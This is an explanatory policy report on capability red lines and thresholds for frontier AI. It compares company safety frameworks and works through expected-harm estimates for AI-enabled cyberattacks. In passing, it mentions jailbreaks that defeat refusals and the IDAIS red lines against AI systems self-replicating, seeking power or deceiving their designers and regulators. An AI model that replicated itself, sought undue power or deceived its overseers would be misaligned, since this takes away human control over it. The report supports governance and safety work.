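# Capability Red Lines for AI Models: Universal or Model-Specific, and How They Are Set and Checked

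## What is a capability red line?

A capability red line is a level of dangerous ability that an artificial intelligence (AI) model should not reach, whatever precautions are in place. Developers and governments use red lines and related limits to try to decide in advance when a model is too dangerous to build, release, or leave without extra safeguards. These limits apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Most concern abilities that could contribute to mass harm: helping with biological or chemical weapons, attacking defended computer networks, replicating outside human control, and automating AI research.

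The standard example of a capability red line is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the policy analyst Holden Karnofsky describes the fear that a model with this ability could take the place of an expert adviser, and so greatly increase the number of people able to produce and release such a weapon.

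A rule-maker could limit this danger in four ways, which *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined for its 166 expert respondents.

A red line forbids the capability itself, so nobody may build a model that can guide the novice, whatever safeguards the developer adds. In the survey's terms, the capability is unacceptable "regardless of mitigations".

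Under a capability threshold, a developer may keep a model with this skill as long as users cannot get the advice from it and thieves cannot steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example that releasing a model must not raise the chance of a malicious actor obtaining a biological weapon by more than 0.01%, a purely illustrative figure. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

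A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as posing systemic risk and gives their providers extra duties. A high count is a rough sign that a model may be powerful enough to deserve a closer look, but it doesn't measure ability in a specific field such as biology.

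Developers know the amount of compute early and can measure it easily, but it is a poor proxy for danger. Harm is what people care about, but nobody can reliably estimate it for AI. Capabilities are a better proxy for danger than compute and easier to estimate than harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as a first filter, capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards, and risk thresholds to help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

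Capability is different from risk because a dangerous ability does no damage by itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls capabilities sources of risk. The harm also depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how well the target defends itself. A model that can guide the novice has the same capability on an isolated computer as on a public website, but the risk is much lower on the isolated computer.

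These definitions are not settled. Schuett and colleagues note that no definition of "red line" is universally accepted, and that "capability threshold" is ambiguous too, since some practitioners use it to mean an ability paired with its safeguards and others to mean the ability alone. Jackson and colleagues trace the strict sense of "red line" to the arms control treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, whose drafters chose to ban these weapons rather than manage their risks. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, uses "red lines" more loosely to mean points that trigger a large response from developers or governments. In that sense, a capability threshold with severe enough consequences is also a red line. This report uses "line" for both where the difference does not matter.

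### What a model can do, how it behaves, how people use it

Not every AI red line concerns capability. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a Forum council, divides red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours. Limits on use apply to people, such as police forces that want to run video surveillance, while limits on behaviour apply to the AI system itself. For example, an AI assistant must not spy through a webcam, even if spying would help it carry out a legitimate request.

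For the biological weapon, a use limit makes it a crime to seek the model's help. A behaviour limit requires the model to refuse, even when a user tries to trick it. A capability limit requires that the model be unable to help. A model that could explain every step but always refuses meets the behaviour limit and still breaks the capability limit.

Whether a red line limits use, behaviour or capability affects what inspectors examine and when. Authorities mostly enforce use limits by penalising violations after they happen. For a behaviour limit, testers leave the model's safeguards on and try to defeat them. For a capability limit, they test what the model could do with its safeguards off, and they can do this before any customer uses it.

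The main reason to limit a model's capabilities, rather than rely on it to refuse harmful requests, is that refusals can be fragile. Karnofsky's primer lists two weaknesses. Users find "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules, and anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that taught it to refuse. But a limit can also hold back useful work, because knowledge that helps an attacker often helps a vaccine researcher too. One participant in the interview study on automating AI research warned that red lines set too early "could handicap beneficial development".

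The international debate has focused mostly on capabilities. In the twenty jurisdictions covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), however, national rules mainly target uses. The paper records only 19 cases of rules aimed at capabilities: ten in the United Arab Emirates, six in Australia and three in India.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the best-known campaign on the subject, mixes all three kinds of limit. Its organisers define red lines as prohibitions on "AI uses or behaviors", then explain behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which describes capability. Their examples of use limits include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Under behaviours they list systems "capable of replicating" themselves without authorisation, which is a capability.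 Their proposed ban on large-scale persuasion applies only when a system is more persuasive than human experts and is used to manipulate large populations. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), from The Future Society, one of the campaign's two lead organisations, uses the fuller formula "applications, capabilities and behaviors". The mixture widens support for the campaign, but it also means that a government could agree to several of the proposed red lines without limiting what any model can do.

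### How to tell whether a model has the ability

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Developers or outside bodies run one to judge whether the model has crossed a red line. Karnofsky's primer describes the ideal evaluation for biological weapons. The experimenters recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise and give all of them basic equipment, search engines and textbooks. One group also gets the model. Everyone then tries to produce and release a particular weapon.

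The difference between the groups is the model's uplift, which is how much better people do at the harmful task with the model than without it. If, to use invented figures, 2 people in 100 succeed without the model and 12 in 100 succeed with it, the uplift is ten percentage points. The control group matters because a model that only repeats what a library already offers gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, similarly describes the shared industry concern as models that significantly enable non-experts "as compared to other baseline resources".

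Marginal risk also depends on a baseline. It is the risk that a model adds to a baseline scenario the assessor chooses. If that scenario already includes rival models with the same skill, the added risk may be small even when the model's uplift over a textbook is large.

Nobody can run the ideal experiment, because a successful participant would have made a real weapon, so testers use substitutes. They may set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a pathogen that does not spread between humans, or ask the model written questions about biology, which is far cheaper. Most substitutes are easier than the real task, so a model that fails one is probably far from the red line, but a model that passes may or may not have reached it. A cautious developer therefore acts on a test trigger, a result that counts as a warning before the ability is clearly present. The gap between the trigger and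 the red line is a safety buffer.

Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. The same model can fail when asked plainly and succeed with better prompts, more computing time, web access or some further training. If testers try less hard than an attacker would, they will underestimate the model. Memorisation causes the opposite error, because a model trained on the test questions can look more capable than it is.

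A model's release condition is who can use it and how. A developer can keep a model for internal use, offer it to vetted customers, run it as a public service, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which can't be undone. To justify a particular release, a developer may write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. That evidence includes test results and proof that the safeguards work.

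### Where the idea came from

Today's capability thresholds grew out of conditional, or if-then, commitments. In these, the developer commits that if a model has capability X, it will delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credits the idea to the testing organisation METR, the researcher Paul Christiano, Karnofsky and the UK government, among others.

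Karnofsky gives a demanding example of such a commitment. It applies to any model that can advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not keep the model. The format appeals for political as much as technical reasons. People who expect models to gain this ability within a year and people who expect they never will can sign the same commitment, because the second group thinks it will require little beyond the testing.

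Companies began to publish policies of this kind in September 2023. Such a document, a safety framework, states the developer's thresholds, tests and safeguards.

Meanwhile, scientists were pressing for firmer prohibitions. Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the meeting's statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five red lines for AI systems: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking undue power, giving substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious losses, and deceiving designers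 or regulators about any of the other four. Some of these limit what a system is able to do, while the one on power limits the actions it takes. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. Tsinghua University reports that the scientists discussed early warning thresholds at a later meeting in Venice.

Two months after Beijing, at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A danger that safeguards can make tolerable is not a red line in the strict sense, but the companies also promised not to develop or deploy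 a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds and may state them as capabilities, as estimates of risk, or in other ways. The commitments are voluntary. Four more companies joined later, and the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts twelve with published frameworks.

In Seoul, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that no authoritative and universally accepted set had appeared by January 2026.

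The Global Call was an attempt to close that gap. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations backed it at its launch on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, and the numbers have since passed 300 and 90. Its signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines that are operational and have "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers' own timetable is more modest, with a General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement by that date to open negotiations on a treaty. The treaty would list prohibitions, provide a means of verifying compliance, and create an independent body to oversee it.

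The organisers endorse no particular red line, which critics have called a weakness. One critic, writing online as habryka, objected, "The central question is what are the lines!" Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a lead organiser, replied that the call was deliberately broad and that the exact wording must be settled in a dedicated negotiation. That is a reasonable way to start diplomacy, but it leaves open whether the signatories agree on where any line should run. Not all the precedents the organisers cite are red lines in the strict sense. One is OpenAI's promise to halt development of models above a critical level of cyber-offence capability "until" it has specified adequate safeguards. Because the halt would then end, the promise sets a capability threshold rather than a strict red line.

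### What "universal" can mean

Supporters of red lines often want them to be universal. The World Economic Forum authors ask that they apply "consistently across contexts, geographies and times", which combines several demands.

A red line can be the same for all models, so that a given level of skill in biology crosses it whether the developer keeps the model in-house or publishes its weights. It can be the same for all developers, which is what the Global Call's signatories mean by making every provider of advanced AI "accountable to shared thresholds". Or it can be the same for all countries, so that a company gains nothing by moving to another country. A line can be universal in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a company can hold all its models to a threshold that no rival accepts, and the EU's compute threshold covers every provider, but only within the law's reach.

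A rule can even be universal for developers and model-specific in its effect. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common floor, a shared minimum that companies may tighten but not loosen. For cyberattacks and biological weapons they would state it as expected harm, and they adjust the estimate for the release condition:

expected harm under a release condition = *s* × expected harm as a public service

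The multiplier *s* is 1 for a public service. It is below 1 for restricted access and can be above 1 for downloadable weights, because users can copy them, retrain them and remove their safeguards. For example, a model might cause $400 million of extra harm a year as a public service, when the limit for all developers is $500 million (both figures are invented). If *s* is 0.5 for vetted customers and 3 for open weights, the expected harm is $200 million with vetted customers and $1.2 billion with open weights. The developer may therefore sell access to the model but may not publish its weights. A rival under the same limit could publish the weights of only a weaker model.

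A red line stated as marginal risk is also hard to apply universally over time, because it moves whenever its baseline does. After one developer has released a model that can guide the novice, the next can argue that its own model adds little risk. A line stated as a fixed ability does not change as the technology advances.

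## Which capabilities have lines been drawn around, and in what words?

AI companies have drawn most of their lines around three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer networks, and automating AI research. These were the most common threats in the twelve safety frameworks METR compared in December 2025. Only some of the twelve companies also cover autonomous replication, mass persuasion or models that deceive their developers. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, for example, while OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework.

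Nearly all of these lines are capability thresholds rather than strict red lines. Even Meta's promise to stop developing a model that reaches its critical level applies only if the company cannot reduce the risk.

METR also counted how many of the twelve companies' frameworks contain each of nine elements, regardless of how strict the element is. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy, and eleven describe how they will protect model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine say when they will test, and nine give conditions for halting deployment. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds, so they promise safeguards without specifying what level of capability would require them.

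None of the twelve companies is Chinese. 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI had promised to publish frameworks but had not done so when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compiled *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. These five developers therefore had no public thresholds to compare with those of their American rivals.

Companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and a page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists that version as the latest. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, which added a tier of "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. METR quotes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025.

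OpenAI was still applying its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) on 7 August 2026, when it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. Axios reported that month that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the framework's wording may have changed since.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The companies' thresholds for weapons differ in whom the model helps, what it helps them do, and what the tester compares the model with. Anthropic's wording below comes from version 3.4 of its policy, and the other companies' wording comes from METR's collection.

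| Company and threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
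| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model makes a threat without human help | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
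| Meta, first outcome | Small groups with low or moderate skill | The spread of known weapons of medium impact | What people can already do by other means |

The lower thresholds are similar. Each concerns people with modest skills or means, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all specify known weapons. Anterola and colleagues therefore think companies could agree on a common minimum more easily for these thresholds than for those covering novel weapons. They warn that the companies agree only in wording, because they have no shared way to measure how much a model helps.

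Google DeepMind describes the attackers by their resources, not their skill, so it is unclear how a tester should treat an expert with few resources or a beginner with many. The companies also cover different weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon include radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic included them in version 2.2 of its policy but now covers only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats as a subject for further research.

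Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI's baseline is what people could do in 2021, when they had search engines and scientific papers but no ChatGPT, so nearly everything that chatbots have since made easier counts as help from the new model. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so it could conclude that its model does not cross the threshold if a rival's model already offers the same help.

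Anthropic had to rewrite its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. Under the old wording, a model crossed the line if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to produce weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In April, the company had published a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, for Claude Opus 4.7. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission in the card that, at face value, "many models already" gave significant help of this kind. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, arguing that such a literal reading missed the danger the policy was meant to address.

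In the new wording, the model must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic explains in footnotes that a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, and that the specialists whom the model replaces number in the hundreds worldwide. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, whereas the old wording required harm "far beyond" it. The revision lowers the harm threshold but makes the test of the model's contribution more specific and probably harder to meet.

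Anthropic did not change the threshold for known weapons, although the same system card says it is "hard to be confident" about whether a model passes it. As a precaution, the company has treated its leading models as if they had crossed this threshold, starting with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5, while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High. A developer can avoid deciding exactly where such a vague threshold lies by adding the safeguards anyway.

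### Cyberattack

The companies agree less about cyberattacks. METR reproduces the thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and Anterola and colleagues also reproduce those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Company and threshold | What crosses it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
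| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | The model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
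| Meta, first outcome | The model breaks into a company network protected by best practice, from start to finish, quickly or for much less than the black-market price |
| Meta, second outcome | The model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take expert teams a month or more on average to find, again quickly or cheaply |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* |
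| xAI | No fixed threshold in its 2025 framework. The company relied on its models' refusals, because outside tests put their skill below that of a human professional |

OpenAI's thresholds concern what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's concerns how much extra damage would follow. To apply OpenAI's High threshold, a tester can give the model a defended network and see whether it breaks in. To apply Google DeepMind's, someone must also forecast how attackers would use the model and how well defenders would respond. Anterola and colleagues divide the forecast for each type of attack into three quantities:

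expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

The assessor makes this calculation with and without the model and takes the difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attack a certain kind of company 10,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If the model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $100 million a year.

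Now suppose defenders use the same model to find and repair their own flaws, and the success rate stays at 2%. The model adds no harm, although it is just as good at breaking into a test network. If it can automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, it crosses OpenAI's High threshold in both cases. It cannot cross Google DeepMind's threshold when it adds no harm, and when it adds $100 million in harm, the answer depends on whether that amount counts as "severe scale".

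Under Google DeepMind's wording, two honest assessors can disagree about the same model because they make different forecasts about criminals. OpenAI's High threshold for weapons compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, but its cyber thresholds have no stated baseline.

Anthropic's policy still has no cyber threshold. In version 2.2, the company listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a capability that needed investigation and wrote that the right threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the entry in version 3.0 (February 2026). The four thresholds in version 3.4 cover known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

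Anthropic does assess cyber risk elsewhere. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet a requirement of Californian law. The framework covers cyber offence and sorts models' capabilities into tiers. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed legislation that would require developers to test for four risks, including offensive cyber operations (Anthropic, 2026).

The missing threshold mattered in April 2026, when two companies released models with strong hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten.

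OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and set up an access programme for trusted users. Anterola and colleagues judged that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but the model triggered no procedure under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The comparison shows a difference between the two companies' written rules, but it does not cover everything Anthropic did to make the model safe.

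Four months later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out cyber capabilities at the next level up, critical, in Astra, one of its upcoming models. A company that acts when it cannot rule out a capability needs less evidence to act than one that waits for proof, even if both use the same threshold.

### The words that decide

Several of these thresholds depend on an adverb or adjective. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it "significantly" helps, and OpenAI's if its help is "meaningful". A tester who measures an uplift of ten percentage points on a laboratory task cannot tell from either framework whether that is enough. To decide, the tester would need a minimum increase, a list of the tasks that count, and a rule for applying results from harmless substitutes to real weapons.

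"Reasonably hardened" is similarly open to interpretation. It could describe a network with the latest software updates but nobody watching for intruders, or one with a security team working around the clock. Meta is more specific, giving the example of a fully updated network with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). A tester applying OpenAI's wording would have to decide which defences the target needs, how much the model may spend, and how often it must succeed. GPT-5.5's two successes in ten attempts were compatible with a High rating, but OpenAI's wording doesn't specify a success rate.

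The meaning of "severe" varies between documents. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI sets its limit at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure that destroyed $5 billion of property would exceed xAI's and California's damage limits but fall far short of OpenAI's. Stelling and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind uses "severe" without defining it.

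### How far companies have put numbers on their lines

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, where 0% meant the framework contained nothing on the matter, 50% meant a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% meant the highest possible standard. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency.

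The group on analysis and evaluation matters most here because it covers how much risk a company will accept and how the company turns that limit into measurable thresholds.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
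| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |

Companies did better at describing thresholds in words than in numbers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored 50% for their verbal thresholds, and Google DeepMind scored 25%. On numerical thresholds, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. No company stated its acceptable risk as a probability combined with a severity. None scored above 10% on setting a numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

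The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and a company could score well with a clear threshold that is far too high. The benchmark was also deliberately ambitious, and a company that adopted the best practices found among all twelve would still have scored only 54% overall. Two results need particular care because SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and the researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

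Some companies avoid numbers on purpose. In its framework, Microsoft defends verbal thresholds for their "important flexibility" while understanding of AI risk is still developing. Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance in 2024, because such tests might miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. It now recommends that developers make a strong case that their safeguards are adequate. It accepts the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment looks like. This flexibility helps companies adjust as they learn, but it leaves outsiders with little to check.

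xAI's 2025 framework allows it to deploy a model that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Anyone with the questions could check this limit, but it measures the model's behaviour, not its capability. METR nevertheless counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds.

xAI had included specific capability thresholds in an earlier draft. It removed them from the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, whose results in cyber tests exceeded the draft limits, according to Stelling and colleagues.

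Magic, another of the twelve companies, uses numbers to define some of its illustrative cyber thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it cuts the cost of finding unknown software flaws at least tenfold for a malicious expert. Another threshold concerns an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million of computing. A model crosses it by giving this attacker a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. A tester would know whom to recruit and how much to spend, but would still have to decide how large a chance is substantial.

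## How is the position of a line chosen?

Few published lines come with an explanation of their position. Anterola and colleagues call the companies' thresholds ad hoc, and Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear how to set them. To replace a phrase such as Magic's "substantial chance" with a number, a developer or regulator has to know how much harm a given chance of success would cause and how much harm is acceptable.

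Koessler and colleagues propose that the developer or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then build a risk model that describes how attackers would use the AI and what damage would follow. The threshold is the capability at which, according to the risk model, the risk would reach the acceptable limit.

Suppose a regulator will accept $1 billion a year of extra damage from ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's computers and demand payment. The risk model predicts 5,000 extra attacks a year on large companies, each costing $4 million if it succeeds. If every attack succeeded, the damage would be $20 billion. The line is therefore the ability to succeed in 5% of attacks, which would cause $1 billion of damage.

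Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates to set the line but not to decide each release, because risk estimates for AI are still unreliable. Setting the line in advance also leaves a company less room to adjust its estimates when a finished model is waiting for release.

### A worked example for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried the method on cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they applied the formula from the previous section (attempts × chance of success × damage per success) with and without the model, then added up the differences.

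One analysis starts from an estimate that, without AI, cybercrime would cost the world $500 billion a year, and divides this sum among ten types of attack. It then estimates how many extra attempts would follow if a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview were open to the public, and how many would succeed.

| Type of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
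|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
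| Data theft, large companies | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Unknown flaws in well-defended organisations | 2,500 | 5% | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
| Attacks through a supplier | 700 | 5% | 1% | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.01 billion |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | 2% | 0.1% | $10 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

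Ransomware against large companies shows how each row is calculated. Without AI, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year. The model adds 10%, or 5,000 attempts, and 60% of these succeed. That makes 3,000 extra successes costing $4 million each, or $12 billion in total. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed six of ten attempted attacks on a simulated network. For the four most demanding types of attack, the estimate assumes that the model mostly attracts less skilled people, who nearly always fail.

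The ten rows add up to $67.9 billion a year. This total applies to a public service. For other release conditions, the authors apply the multiplier *s*, which they build from five estimates:

*s* = access × ability retained × speed × chance of escaping detection + leakage

Suppose 10% of attackers can get an account, the service gives them half the model's full ability at half the speed, and monitoring misses 20% of them. Multiplying these figures gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.005. If leakage, such as theft of the model, adds 0.002, the multiplier is 0.007. These figures are invented, and the next table gives the paper's own values.

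| Release condition | *s* for low-skill attackers | *s* for attackers of large companies | *s* for state-level attackers | Added harm a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
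| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Vetting works less well against states than against petty criminals because a state can set up a convincing front company.

The paper then compares these totals with $1 billion, a figure taken from California's SB 53. Since $1 billion is 1.47% of $67.9 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what a public service would allow to stay under the benchmark. For a benchmark of $500 million, the figure is 0.74%. With the paper's values, vetted access meets both benchmarks and safety filters alone meet neither.

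### How far to trust the 1.5%

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of the inputs themselves. They picked the ten rows of the baseline to add up to $500 billion, so the rows are not independent findings. They also chose the release multipliers without measurements. To check the figure for vetted customers, an auditor would need to know how often identity checks admit the wrong person, users defeat the safeguards, and thieves take over accounts. Much of this information may not be public.

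The $500 billion baseline comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and worldwide spending on security. Their 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Every result scales with the baseline, so the added harm from a public service could be from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. As the harm rises across that range, the permitted exposure falls from about 7% to 0.7%. Americans and others reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, which the analysis treats as a lower bound. Even with that as the baseline, a public service would add about $2.3 billion in harm.

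The success rates are also uncertain. A second estimate for large companies, which multiplies the chances of completing each stage of an attack, gives 8.4% instead of 60%. The paper leaves this sevenfold gap as an open question. Using 8.4% in both large-company rows would cut their combined harm from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, but the overall total would fall only to about $52 billion.

The estimate leaves out any benefit defenders get from AI, which makes the total too high. If better defences prevented half the added harm from phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against smaller companies, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If they prevented all of it, the total would be about $18 billion. The estimate also leaves out any help the model gives to existing attackers, which lowers the total. If criminals who already attack large companies with ransomware raised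 their success rate from 50% to 60%, that alone would add $20 billion.

None of these changes brings a public service below $1 billion a year. The benchmark is a bigger problem, because SB 53's $1 billion is damage from a single incident, while the paper's total is for a whole year. Most of that total comes from millions of small crimes. A successful attack costs more than $1 billion on average in only two of the ten rows, critical infrastructure and national-scale compromise. On the paper's inputs, the model adds about 0.0026 such successes a year, or one every 380 years. Attacks through suppliers average $500 million, so some would also exceed $1 billion, but the model adds only about one successful supplier attack every three years. A model can therefore do far more than $1 billion of damage a year while rarely causing the kind of disaster the law describes. The paper notes the mismatch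 and uses the figure only as a rough reference, so nobody has yet taken the first of the two steps, deciding how much yearly harm is acceptable.

The calculation also does not show where to draw a line. It still gives $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack, because its inputs for phishing and fraud do not depend on that test. Every model considered is far over the limit as a public service, so the limit does not correspond to any level of hacking skill. The paper instead proposes a minimum line at the point where a model first completes the whole simulated attack, which no model had done before 2026, and says this line would stand even if the dollar figures changed. The calculation is more useful for comparing release conditions, but only if someone measures the multipliers.

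### Why there is no number for biological weapons

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with deaths and injuries in place of dollars, but they don't give values for the number of attacks or the harm per attack. They focus on the chance that an attack succeeds, which they split into six stages: planning, obtaining materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, releasing it and avoiding detection. An attacker has to complete every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

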